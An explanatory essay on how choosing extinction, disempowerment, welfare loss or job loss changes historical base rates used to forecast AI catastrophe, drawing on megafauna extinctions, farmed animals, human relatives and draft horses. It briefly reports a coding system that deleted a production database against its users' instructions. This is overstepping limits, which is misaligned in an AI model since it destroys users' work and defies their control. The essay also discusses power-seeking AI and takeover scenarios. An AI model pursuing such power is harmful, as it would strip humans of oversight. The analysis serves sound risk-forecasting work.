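# How the outcome counted changes base rates of AI catastrophe

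## Base rates, reference classes and the four outcomes

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar to the one they want to forecast. A base rate is the share of those cases in which a stated outcome occurred. For example, if a surgeon tells a patient that 5 in 100 people have complications after an operation, the base rate is 5% and the reference class is the people who had that operation.

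Both terms come up often in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so people estimate how likely one is by looking at older events that resemble the arrival of machines more capable than their makers. They point to the spread of humans among other animals, to draft horses after the tractor, to conquered peoples, or to workers whose jobs went to machines. Then they ask how often things went badly for the side that fell behind. "Badly" can mean that the weaker side died out, that it lost power for good, that its members lived worse, or only that nobody needed its work any more. The same history can give a different rate for each of these outcomes.

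### Why forecasters start from base rates

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was writing a school textbook with a group at the Hebrew University. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reprints his account of asking the group how long it would be before they handed a completed textbook to the Ministry of Education. Everyone wrote down an answer, and all the answers fell between a year and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked one member, a curriculum expert who had himself estimated around two years, how other groups had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could not think of one that had finished in less than seven or eight years.

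*Inside/Outside View*, a community wiki entry last edited in 2021, distinguishes an inside view, which works from the details of the case at hand, from an outside view, which sets those details aside and looks at how similar cases went. The slips of paper gave an inside view, and the expert's second answer gave an outside view. A forecaster can start from the outside view and then adjust it. When Kahneman asked how his group compared with the others, the expert rated it slightly below average, which would raise a 40% chance of failure a little.

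There is decent evidence that good forecasters have this habit. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) studied the written reasons people gave for their predictions in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. When asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile within a window of about three months, one forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. The researchers trained a text classifier to score each rationale for this second kind of reasoning, which draws on similar past events, and averaged the scores for each person. Across 1,948 yearly records of individual forecasters, that score correlated with accuracy at 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. No other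 feature measured had a stronger correlation. In a separate sample of 485 paid online workers, the correlation was 0.18.

These are correlations, so better forecasters may differ from others in several ways. Most of the questions also ran for only a few weeks to about a year. Nobody has a comparable track record on questions about what AI will have done by the end of the century.

### Choosing the class

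The reference class was obvious for Kahneman's textbook, but it is not for AI. As *Multitudinous outside views* points out, forecasters have to decide which events are similar before they count anything, and that decision rests on an idea of similarity they already hold. The arrival of advanced AI is an individual case. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a 2025 paper in the journal *Philosophy of Science*, argues that statistical tools cannot solve the problem of choosing a reference class for an individual case, though they can shrink it for somebody who makes a great many predictions at once.

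Disputes about which reference class to use for AI tend to turn into reference-class tennis, in which each side answers the other's class with a rival one. One person compares AI to a cleverer species and cites the animals that humans wiped out, while another compares it to earlier machines and cites the workers who found new jobs. Neither has a rule for deciding which class is right, and some people, such as Yudkowsky (2005) in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, deny that any past situation is similar enough to use.

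When an interviewer asked Kahneman how to choose a reference class, he deferred to Bent Flyvbjerg at Oxford as the expert, and guessed that Flyvbjerg would say to pick more than one and compare their statistics. If the statistics roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, it needs more thought. This advice is sensible, but it only works if the statistics for every class are about the same outcome. In the exchange about species and machines, one player is counting extinctions and the other is counting jobs, so they could both be right about their own history without disagreeing.

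### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

A group is extinct when it has no living members, and the test is whether anyone can find one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies this definition to humans strictly, so a disaster that killed billions would not count as extinction if some people survived. A population that could no longer reproduce would not count as extinct until its last member died.

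Permanent disempowerment means that the group survives but loses control over its own future and never regains it. A case qualifies if the group ran its own affairs beforehand, somebody else can now overrule it on the matters that shape its future, and it has no working way to get that power back. A prosperous group can still be disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a version in which humans stay numerous and comfortable while their influence over the direction of civilization disappears. They exclude temporary cases, so ordinary delegation becomes disempowerment in their sense only when people permanently lose the means of taking the decisions back.

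Nobody can observe the "never" in that definition, so a historian has to use a stand-in, such as "had not regained control by the end of the period". This will overcount, because some peoples recover their independence after a very long time.

Loss of welfare means that members of the group live worse lives than before, or worse than they otherwise would have. Comparing welfare requires first choosing a measure, such as length of life, food, disease or pain. The two comparisons can give different results. For example, a people's life expectancy might rise from 40 to 45 after a conquest, while that of similar, unconquered peoples nearby rises to 60. The conquered people live longer than before, but probably not as long as they would have without the conquest. Anyone counting these losses has to state which comparison they use. The second is much harder to make because it depends on a guess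 about what would have happened otherwise.

A group loses its economic role when its labour is worth less to those who use it than the cost of feeding, housing or paying the labourers. Draft horses lost theirs once tractors and trucks did the same work for less. A weaver who loses a job at the loom and finds one on the railway still has an economic role, although weaving as a trade may have lost its own.

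The first two outcomes appear on Sienicki and Sienicki's list of existential endpoints, where the third entry is an irreversible collapse of civilization. The other two, loss of welfare and loss of economic role, are not on that list. They still belong in any comparison of historical records, because many people have them in mind when they cite the horse or the displaced worker.

### Counting the cases

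With the outcome settled, the base rate is a fraction:

rate = k / n

Here k is the number of cases that suffered the outcome, and n is the number that could have suffered it. Changing the definition of the outcome changes k and, less obviously, n. Draft horses, for example, never had self-rule to lose, so the number at risk of disempowerment is zero and the rate is 0/0, which is undefined. Recording it as 0% would be falsely reassuring.

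In an invented example, ten populations each meet a more powerful newcomer. A century later, one has died out, four have lost self-rule, three live worse than before and eight have lost their former work. The base rate ranges from 10% to 80%, depending on which outcome is counted. A population can have more than one of these outcomes.

| Outcome (invented figures) | k | n | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
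| Extinction | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Loss of welfare | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Loss of economic role | 8 | 10 | 80% |

Someone could truthfully say that 10% of these same encounters ended in catastrophe to reassure people, or 80% to alarm them, depending on which outcome they counted. The denominator can change too. If two of the ten societies were already under foreign rule when the newcomer arrived, only eight had any self-rule to lose, so the same four losses give a rate of 50% instead of 40%.

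The outcomes in the table are not successive steps in which a group loses its work, then its comfort, then its power and finally its life. Of the eight populations that lost their work, at most three live worse and at most one died out, so at least four survived and live no worse than before. Some of those may live better, like people who retire on a good pension. A conquered people, on the other hand, can lose its power and work harder than ever for its new rulers. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly treat their own endpoints as a family rather than a linear scale of damage.

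Whether one outcome tends to bring on another is a separate question that requires a conditional rate, which is how often one outcome follows when another has already happened. For example, we would need to know how many of the eight populations that lost their work also lost self-rule. The table does not show which populations had both outcomes, so the figure could be anywhere from two to four of the eight.

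Current definitions of AI risk already produce this kind of divergence. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compared definitions of "loss of control" over AI. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report's stricter definition requires systems to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped an entire production database after its users had told it to change nothing. That counts as a loss of control under the first definition but not under the second, which no case had met when they wrote.

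The same researchers reviewed 130 works for loss-of-control scenarios and found 12 that were concrete enough to use, four of which ended in human extinction. A scenario qualified only if they could estimate the economic cost of its outcome. They excluded human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature". They acknowledge that the cost of extinction is comparatively easy to estimate, so extinction probably makes up a larger share of the 12 than it otherwise would. An outcome that is hard to measure can be left out of a count even if nobody judged it unlikely.

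### What else has to stay fixed

Two rates are only comparable if they also share a time horizon, a unit and a moment of measurement.

The horizon is the time allowed for the outcome to occur. If Kahneman's curriculum groups had been counted after five years, all of them would have been unfinished, a failure rate of 100%. The rate is 40% when the count is made after each group has either finished or given up. A longer horizon therefore lowers the failure rate for these groups, but it can only add cases of extinction, since a species that lasts a century beside humans may not last a millennium.

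The unit is what counts as one case, which can be an individual, a group or a species. If an epidemic kills nine in ten people in a nation, the death rate is 90% counted by individuals, and the extinction rate is zero counted by nations. This matters for AI because people usually fear for the whole human species, but the cases in human history are mostly groups within the species. When one of those groups disappeared, people elsewhere survived.

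The moment of measurement, when someone checks how the group is doing, can change the result for welfare but not for extinction, which looks the same at any time after the event. A people may be far worse off twenty years after an upheaval and better off after two hundred, but those harmed by the change will not be the ones who benefit. A fair count also has to begin with every people or species that existed at the start, because a list of those that exist today has an extinction rate of zero by construction.

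### When disempowerment counts as a catastrophe

None of this settles which of the four outcomes deserves the word "catastrophe". For disempowerment, the best-known attempt to argue the point is an explicit premise in Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. By an existential catastrophe he loosely means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilization. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

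1. People will be able to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand how power works (65%).
2. They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to use anyway (40%).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
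5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product of the six probabilities is about 5%, and in May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His original figures show how much the outcome counted changes the probability within a single forecast. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives about 14% for a trillion dollars of damage. Including the fifth gives 5.4% for permanent disempowerment, and including the sixth gives 5.1% for existential catastrophe. Extinction is not among the premises, although Carlsmith discusses it as one route to disempowerment.

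The last step is so small because Carlsmith is nearly sure of the sixth premise, though he admits he had not thought about it very much. The main reason he gives to doubt it is that the systems that took over might go on to create a good future, which would make the loss of human power far less bad. He thinks it would be a mistake to expect this on the grounds that all sufficiently intelligent minds come to want the same right things, since a system built to lose at chess will not start trying to win as it gets smarter. He is more open to other possibilities, such as AI systems that are conscious and happy, or that share some human values. He limits the premise to unintended disempowerment because he thinks that sharing power with AI may turn out to be right if people choose it knowingly.

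A reader who accepts his first five numbers but is more hopeful about such a future might give the sixth premise 50%. That reader would get 2.7% for existential catastrophe, but still 5.4% for permanent disempowerment.

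## What happened to other animals when humans spread

A gorilla is far stronger than a person, but gorillas' survival now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff's collection of historical rates that might apply to AI, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom making this comparison. Bostrom argued that if machines came to surpass human brains in general intelligence, the fate of humans could depend on the machines in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem.

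Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, call it the second species argument and set it out in four steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they are better at thinking and coordinating.
2. So if another "species" appeared with better abilities than humans have, it would dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. So AI will dominate humans.

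The conclusion is about domination, and a dominated species can be extinct, like the mammoth, or numerous, like the chicken. *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, the fuller version on AI Impacts' wiki, concludes that humans would lose control over the future, and it treats extinctions as one sign of the control that humans have over animals. All four outcomes apply to wild animals except loss of an economic role, which they never had.

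### How many species died out

*Megafauna biomass tradeoff as a driver of Quaternary and future extinctions* (Barnosky, 2008) reports that half of all mammal species heavier than 44 kg died out between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, as *Homo sapiens* spread across the world. At least 178 of some 360 species of these large animals, or megafauna, disappeared, including mammoths, ground sloths and sabre-toothed cats. The largest species died out at a higher rate. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000.

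Extinction rates are much lower when the count includes all mammals or all species. Fewer than 100 of roughly 6,000 mammal species are known to have died out since 1500. Across all kinds of organisms, ABC Color's *La actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500* (2026) reports 951 extinctions among the 175,909 species on the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) Red List of Threatened Species. The 951 include 83 species that survive only in captivity or cultivation.

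| Species counted | Period | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plant-eating land mammals of a tonne or more | Late Quaternary, to the year 1000 | 81% |
| Mammals over 44 kg | 50,000 to 3,000 years ago | about 50% |
| All mammals, counting only the losses over 44 kg | 50,000 to 3,000 years ago | about 4% |
| All mammals | since 1500 | under 2% |
| All species on the Red List | since 1500 | about 0.5% |

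The percentage falls between the second row and the fourth mostly because the denominator is larger. Most mammal species are small, many of them rodents and bats, and Svenning and colleagues report very few extinctions among mammals of 1 to 9 kg. Barnosky gives 4,629 as the number of living mammal species known when he wrote. Adding the 178 lost large species makes 4,807, so the extinctions that removed 49% of large mammal species removed 3.7% of all mammal species.

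The starting date accounts for the rest. A count that begins in 1500 covers only species that had survived until then, so it leaves out the mammoths and ground sloths, which died out long before.

Small animals also had advantages. Large animals breed slowly and live at low densities, so even modest hunting can kill them faster than they reproduce, and each kill gives a hunter more meat. This makes it hard to say which row of the table applies to humans. As Barnosky points out, humans are megafauna by weight, at about 67 kg on average. But more than eight billion people live almost everywhere on Earth, and nobody expects AI to hunt them for meat. The 50% figure comes from large, scarce, edible animals, and I see no good argument for applying it to humans unchanged.

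The losses also varied a great deal by place. Barnosky's figures range from 88% of large mammal genera (groups of closely related species) in Australia to 21% in Africa, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for longest. The figures also depend on whether a genus counts as lost if it survived on another continent. Eurasia lost 9 of its 26 genera, or 35%, but five of the nine survived elsewhere. Counting only the genera that vanished everywhere gives 15%.

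More extinctions may be on the way. In December 2026, the Ukrainian outlet TSN reported in *Земля наближається до масового вимирання* that 26% of mammal species were threatened, according to the IUCN's latest figures. Svenning and colleagues put the share at about 47% among living mammals of 10 kg or more, so larger mammals are still at greater risk. "Threatened" means at risk of extinction, and some of these species will recover. Freitas-Groff uses a projection that about 16% of mammal species will be extinct within a century, at least eight times the share lost since 1500.

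### Humans or climate

These rates support the second species argument only if humans caused the losses, but the climate was also changing fast at the time. Barnosky blames both, arguing that human population growth and hunting coincided with a cold spell that left less food for large animals. *Quantitative global analysis of the role of climate and people* (2012) compared the timing of extinctions on five landmasses with climate records and dates of human arrival, and also found that the two together explained the pattern best.

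Later studies have increasingly identified humans as the main cause. In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (2014), Sandom, Faurby and colleagues mapped the losses country by country and reached the conclusion in their title. Svenning and colleagues reviewed the field ten years later and found little evidence that climate had a major influence. One reason they give is that earlier climate swings over tens of millions of years had not caused such selective losses of large animals.

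The most direct test comes from the DNA of animals that survived. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) used the genomes of 139 living species to estimate how large each population had been at different times. The researchers fitted a model based on climate to the period from 742,000 to 100,000 years ago, then used it to predict later population sizes. The predictions were accurate at first but grew steadily worse, with the largest errors in the last 25,000 years. Of 32 models fitted to the whole period, the most accurate used only the dates when humans arrived or became established.

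The research groups behind these papers overlap somewhat, so the papers are not fully independent confirmations. Still, hardly anyone now denies that humans contributed to the extinctions, and the current dispute is over how much climate contributed.

### The animals that survived

Bergman and colleagues also found that 91% of the 139 surviving species of large mammals declined after the other half disappeared, although the survivors might have been expected to benefit from the food left over. They estimate that the total number and total weight of wild megafauna have fallen by 92% to 95% over the past 50,000 years. A count of extinctions leaves out these declines because all 139 species survived.

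Estimates of biomass, the combined weight of living things, point the same way. According to *Circling the drain*, vertebrates weighed some 300 million tons 11,000 years ago, and humans were a tiny fraction of that. By 2015 the total was 1,850 million tons, of which domesticated animals made up 76%, humans 23% and wildlife 1%. That 1% is about 18 million tons, which implies that wildlife has lost about 94% of its total weight. This figure is rough because the count leaves out birds, amphibians and seals, and the 1% is rounded.

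The estimate of mammal biomass before the extinctions is even less certain. A widely cited 2018 census of Earth's biomass by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated that large land mammals, including humans and livestock, now weigh more than four times as much in total as they did before the extinctions. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* points out that the earlier figure came from Barnosky's 2008 estimate, and that both Barnosky and the census team had warned how uncertain it was. If past herds were larger than Barnosky assumed, wild animals have declined even more. The direction of these changes is not in doubt. The more recent paper *Biomass distribution of sympatric mammals in a European temperate forest* repeats that wild mammals now weigh less in total than before humans, while all mammals together weigh more.

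Recent surveys show the same process within a single lifetime. *Extreme Wildlife Declines and Concurrent Increase in Livestock Numbers in Kenya* found that numbers of 18 common wild species in Kenya's rangelands fell by an average of 68% between 1977 and 2016, while sheep and goats increased by 76%. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compared the mammals living today at 73 sites in the Caatinga, a dry forest region of Brazil, with those that could have lived there historically. The mammals' combined weight had fallen by 77%, and 37 of the 51 species had lost more than half their range.

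None of this measures control directly. A wild species does not govern itself as a nation does, so "disempowerment" fits it only loosely. The nearest equivalent is whether humans can now decide if the species survives, and whether the species can change that.

There are seven living species of great ape besides humans: two gorillas, three orangutans, the chimpanzee and the bonobo. All seven depend on human decisions about logging, hunting and protected land, so by this test their disempowerment rate is 100%, while their extinction rate is 0%. The 0% figure understates extinction, though, because a list of living species leaves out the extinct ones. Svenning and colleagues mention several orangutans among the species that southern Asia lost.

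Animals that recover still depend on humans. After commercial whaling stopped in the North Pacific, the number of adult sei whales rose from about 15,000 in the mid-1970s to about 45,000 in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Sei whales rebound, swine fever ravages Indonesian pigs*. Hunters had wiped out the Arabian oryx in the wild by the 1970s, but it now has 1,200 adults there because people bred it in captivity and released it. Both outcomes are good for the animals, and humans chose both. Someone who hopes that a powerful AI would treat humans kindly can fairly cite the oryx, but humans would then depend on the AI's choices as the oryx depended on ours.

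### Farmed animals

Chickens, pigs and cattle survived the spread of humans and are among the most numerous large animals that have ever lived. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* estimates that livestock production takes up over a quarter of the world's land surface. Judged by survival or population, these animals did better than almost any wild species.

Many people who study animal welfare think farmed animals have bad lives. A chicken raised for meat usually lives in a crowded shed until it is slaughtered at about six weeks old, and many breeding sows spend long periods in crates too narrow to turn around in. Humans bred these animals to grow fast or produce a lot, which sometimes harms their legs, hearts or bones.

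This is difficult to turn into a rate because the share depends on whether we count species or weight. Humans farm only a few dozen species, a tiny share of the total, but domesticated animals outweigh wildlife 76 to 1, according to the figures in *Circling the drain*. It is also hard to compare farmed animals' lives with what would have happened otherwise, because most of these animals would never have existed. Their wild ancestors faced hunger, parasites and predators, and most of their young died. It is reasonable to think that a caged hen lives worse than a wild junglefowl, but nobody has measured the difference well enough to settle it.

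The parallel with AI is weaker here as well. Farmed animals live as they do because humans want meat, milk and eggs from their bodies. An AI system would have a reason to keep people in large numbers and poor conditions only if it had some comparable use for them. Farming does show, however, that a species can multiply under a more powerful one without its members doing well.

Svenning and colleagues note that the Indian aurochs, a wild ox, survives only in its domesticated form. Whether it is extinct depends on whether its domesticated descendants count as the same animal.

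### Neanderthals and other human relatives

The extinction rate for the closest relatives of *Homo sapiens* depends on the same question. Some people consider these relatives the best comparison for humans facing AI. Neanderthals lived in the same places as *Homo sapiens* and hunted the same prey, so they competed with *Homo sapiens* more directly than elephants did. AI systems that do human work might compete with humans in a similar way.

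By the blogger Scott Alexander's count, an intelligent species has produced a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, as when *Australopithecus* led to *Homo habilis* and *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Each time, he says, the successor wiped out its predecessor, which gives a base rate of about 100%. Alexander was answering the argument that the base rate for AI must be about 0% because no major invention has ever killed everyone. He wanted to show that either side can find a base rate that supports its view, and he did not present 100% as his forecast.

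Freitas-Groff built his species rates from humans, apes, primates and invasive mammals, and left out extinct human relatives. When a reader asked about them, he said the true rate was very unclear. He roughly estimated that *Homo sapiens* might have caused the extinction of one of about 18 species in the genus *Homo*, or about 6%.

Alexander's 100% and Freitas-Groff's 6% are based on the same fossils. No other human species is known to survive, so Alexander's 100% is right if the outcome counted is extinction. Freitas-Groff gets 6% by asking what happened to each species and who was responsible.

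Some species may have turned into their successors. If a population changes gradually until biologists give it a new name, the old species has no living members, even if none of its members died early. This is a serious problem for Alexander's list, which consists of ancestors and descendants.

Attributing extinctions to climate change removes more cases from the count. The study that Freitas-Groff found most convincing concluded that climate change drove most extinctions in the genus *Homo*. He accepts that humans killed off the megafauna, but most *Homo* extinctions happened much earlier, so the evidence about mammoths may not apply to them.

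People whose ancestors lived outside Africa typically have around 2% Neanderthal DNA from interbreeding, and Freitas-Groff does not count a species as extinct if it merged into a larger population this way. He still treats Neanderthals as a possible case, because *Homo sapiens* may have contributed to their dying out. He considers the evidence weaker for *Homo floresiensis*, a small-bodied species from the Indonesian island of Flores. Including both would give 2 in 18, or 11%. Someone who thinks the Neanderthals were mostly absorbed could remove them, leaving only the doubtful case of *Homo floresiensis*, or none.

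If extinction means that no living members remain, absorption into another population counts as extinction, and the Neanderthals are extinct whether or not they were absorbed. Most people would still regard absorption as a very different fate from starvation or massacre. Some hope for a version of it with AI. AI Impacts quotes an essay in which Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, called a merger of humans and machines probably the best case.

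The denominator of 18 is too large because most of those species disappeared before *Homo sapiens* spread out of Africa and were never at risk from it. Perhaps four or five were still alive, among them the Neanderthals, the Denisovans of Asia and the small-bodied humans of Flores and of Luzon in the Philippines. All of them are now extinct, so the extinction rate from any cause is 100%. If *Homo sapiens* was responsible for one or two of those extinctions, the rate is between 20% and 50%. That range seems more informative than either 6% or 100%, but it rests on a handful of cases and a guess about what caused each extinction.

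### Thousands of extinctions with one cause

Almost every loss described so far was caused by a single species, humans. A base rate is only as reliable as the number of independent cases behind it, so even a long list of these losses is weak evidence about what species other than humans would do.

The second species argument depends on how often a newcomer as far ahead of its neighbours as humans were goes on to cause mass extinction. Humans are the only such newcomer so far, and they did cause one. Someone who started out treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would, after that one case, expect a rate of 67%, with a 95% range from 16% to 99%. Counting the 361 large mammals as independent cases would give a rate of 49%, since 178 were lost, with a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points either way. But they all belong to the same case, as would another thousand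 extinct species, so adding those species would not narrow the range of 16% to 99%.

Human arrivals in separate places provide a little more evidence. Barnosky notes that extinctions, especially of birds, soon followed on nearly every island where people landed. This repetition makes coincidence an unlikely explanation, but the same species landed each time, with the same need for food and land.

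Freitas-Groff tries to correct for the problem by counting other intelligent species too. There are eight living great ape species, including humans, and he knows of no widespread extinctions caused by the other seven. He therefore divides the 50% loss of megafauna by eight, which gives 6.25%. Dividing by about 450 primate species instead gives 0.11%.

The division is easier to judge when written out:

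expected loss = p × 50%

Here p is the chance that AI will affect other species as humans have, and the formula assumes that otherwise AI will cause no extinctions. Dividing by eight or by 450 sets p at one in eight or one in 450, and neither number is based on evidence about AI. Someone who thinks AI will exceed humans by as much as humans exceed gorillas would put p much higher, and the fossil record can't show that they are wrong.

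Some cases involving invasive animals don't depend on human intelligence. Freitas-Groff cites research on island birds in which each introduced mammal predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters had no effect. So what the newcomer eats seems to matter a good deal, and a rat can do damage even if some of the birds are at least as intelligent.

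### Whether intelligence was the reason

The argument's first step is that humans dominate because of their minds. One of several objections is that more intelligent animals do not generally dominate less intelligent ones. Grace and Young observe that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not come to dominate them. Carlsmith similarly points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

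A defender can reply that the advantage appears only above some threshold. Barnosky's history fits this reasonably well, since earlier species of *Homo* lived among the large animals of Eurasia for at least 400,000 years without significant extinctions before *Homo sapiens* arrived. But Svenning and colleagues see emerging evidence that some losses began with those earlier humans. A threshold would also explain why there is only one case to study, but it makes the argument harder to test, because a defender can say that any clever species that failed to take over was below the threshold.

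Another objection is that humans became dangerous through culture, by sharing what they learned and storing it in tools and writing. A lone human in a forest is no great threat to a gorilla. If so, greater individual intelligence might not be enough for AI to dominate. I think this objection is weaker than it first appears, because AI systems learn from that same stored knowledge and developers can copy a trained system thousands of times.

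AI Impacts adds that "cognitive abilities" is a very broad term. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but this gives it no power over people, so anyone making the argument has to specify which abilities matter.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, reject the comparison more thoroughly. They know of no case apart from humans in which a more intelligent species wiped out a less intelligent one, and they give an example of the reverse. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction that killed many animals that were presumably smarter than plants. They argue that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting or overconsuming it, or changing its environment, and that current AI does none of these things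 to humans.

Freitas-Groff answers a similar objection, that disease, predation and over-harvesting drove the animal extinctions and that these causes might have nothing to do with AI. He suggests they are all part of one process, in which a species expands and uses what it finds without regard for its neighbours. An AI that took over land and energy for its own purposes would be doing the same thing, even if it didn't hunt people. The Devonian plants arguably support his view, since they helped to kill animals without any hostility towards them.

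Species also cooperate with each other. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* discusses mutualism, in which each side provides something the other needs, as one way humans and a powerful AI could coexist. Richards and colleagues think this outcome is more likely because AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and a superintelligent system would presumably see this. They accept that this could change if mining, shipping, power generation and chip manufacturing all ran without human labour. The system might then decide that it no longer needed humans.

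## Draft horses after tractors and trucks

Draft horses are a better case than wild animals for studying the loss of an economic role, because wild animals never had one. People bred and fed draft horses for their work, and by the middle of the twentieth century American farmers needed almost none of them. Economists have compared human workers to these horses since at least the 1960s, and writers on AI now use the same history to argue that humans could die out.

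### When machines made more work for horses

For a long time new machines raised the demand for horses. A horse towing a canal boat can move about 50 times the weight it can pull on a cart, so canals made transport cheaper. People then shipped far more goods, which kept canals from putting most carting horses out of work. Railways did destroy the coach services that ran alongside them. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of coaches a day fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But The Scientist's *Horse sense*, a review of Ann Greene's history of working horses, reports that locomotives increased the use of horses because passengers and freight still had to get to and from the station.

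Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at the Hoover Institution, notes that some people at the time expected canals, railways or even bicycles to make horses obsolete. He thinks they were right in the long run but underestimated how hard horses would be to replace. The number of horses in the United States rose from about 7 million in 1860 to nearly 25 million in 1900, according to the history blog Stravaganza (2011). The human population grew from about 31 million to 76 million over the same period, so the number of horses per person rose by almost half. Around 130,000 horses worked in Manhattan alone in 1900, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *In The City*.

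Anyone forecasting from this record in 1900 would have had a century of reassuring evidence, but the number of horses peaked less than twenty years later. Nick Bostrom explains what changed in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted on the blog Afflictor. Ploughs and carriages were complements that made each horse more productive, while tractors and cars were substitutes that did the work without the horse.

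The economist Brad DeLong, in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, compares horses with coal. As steam engines came to need less coal for each unit of work, people burned more coal in total because so many new uses became worthwhile. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. DeLong points out that it depends on demand growing readily as the price falls and on new uses continuing to appear. Horses benefited similarly for as long as cheaper transport created tasks that only a horse could do.

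### The fall in numbers

Horses disappeared from cities first. The number of horses off farms fell from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 by 1925, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a study of how tractors spread across American farms. Microsoft's *The Day the Horse Lost Its Job* describes one of the last steps in New York's shift away from horses, a ceremony in Brooklyn in December 1922 at which a motor fire engine replaced a team of horses.

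The decline on farms took longer. The table combines figures from Olmstead and Rhode with figures from Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Fall since 1918 |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 (peak) | 26.7 million | – |
| 1920 | almost 26 million | about 3% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 28% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 46% |
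| 1950 | 7.8 million | 71% |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | 87% |
| 1960 | under 3 million | about 89% |
| 1999 | 3.2 million | 88% |

Writers who cite the case often put the fall at 80% or 85%, which is slightly too low for farms. Another 2.1 million horses and similar animals lived outside farms in 1999, making 5.3 million in all. People kept almost all of them for recreation.

In December 2025, Andy Jones, who works at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that 90% of US horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Farm counts fell by 59% between those years, from 19.1 million to 7.8 million. His chart shows horses per person, but adjusting for human population growth, from about 123 million to 151 million, only raises the fall to 67%. A figure of 90% is about right for the four decades after 1918.

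The error matters because Jones was writing about speed. He hoped that human workers would get the two decades he thought horses had, but horses had about four. But the decline did accelerate. By Csorba's figures, the number of animals fell by 44% in the twenty years to 1940, by 46% in the next ten and by 57% in the eight after that.

### Why owners stopped breeding horses

A farmer had a reason to keep a horse while

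value of its work ≥ cost of its upkeep

Draft horses took a lot of land and labor to keep. A mature farm horse ate the output of about three acres of cropland a year, and between 1880 and 1920 farm animals of this kind consumed the output of roughly 22% of the country's harvested cropland. Olmstead and Rhode cite an estimate that farmers spent 792 million hours caring for draft animals in 1944. Farms had 12.6 million of these animals that year, so each took about 63 hours of care.

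Tractors lowered the value of a horse's work one task at a time. Early models could plough, but they were too big and clumsy to weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, which went on sale in 1924, could do both. Rubber tyres, which spread through the 1930s, made tractors useful for hauling too. Even so, in 1940 more than half of American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, while fewer than 5% had a tractor and no animals. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s.

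As demand for horses fell, so did their price. In real terms, a mature horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Feed also became cheaper, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. These lower prices helped horses compete with tractors for a while and slowed their replacement, especially in the South, where Caterpillar's California dealers shipped some of the horses that farmers had traded in.

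Breeders reacted much sooner than one would guess from the total number of horses. Olmstead and Rhode divide the price of a grown horse by the cost of raising a colt. Breeding is profitable when this ratio is above one, and buying a grown horse is cheaper when it is below one. They found that a permanent 10% fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts relative to the herd by roughly 7% to 9%.

By 1931 the Department of Agriculture was warning that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the population. The average age of the animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. In the mid-1920s, when only about 7% of farms had a tractor, horses already made up just 15% to 30% of new investment in farm power. A count of colts in 1925 would have been a better guide to the future of horses than a count of all live horses, which would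 have found more than 20 million.

### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

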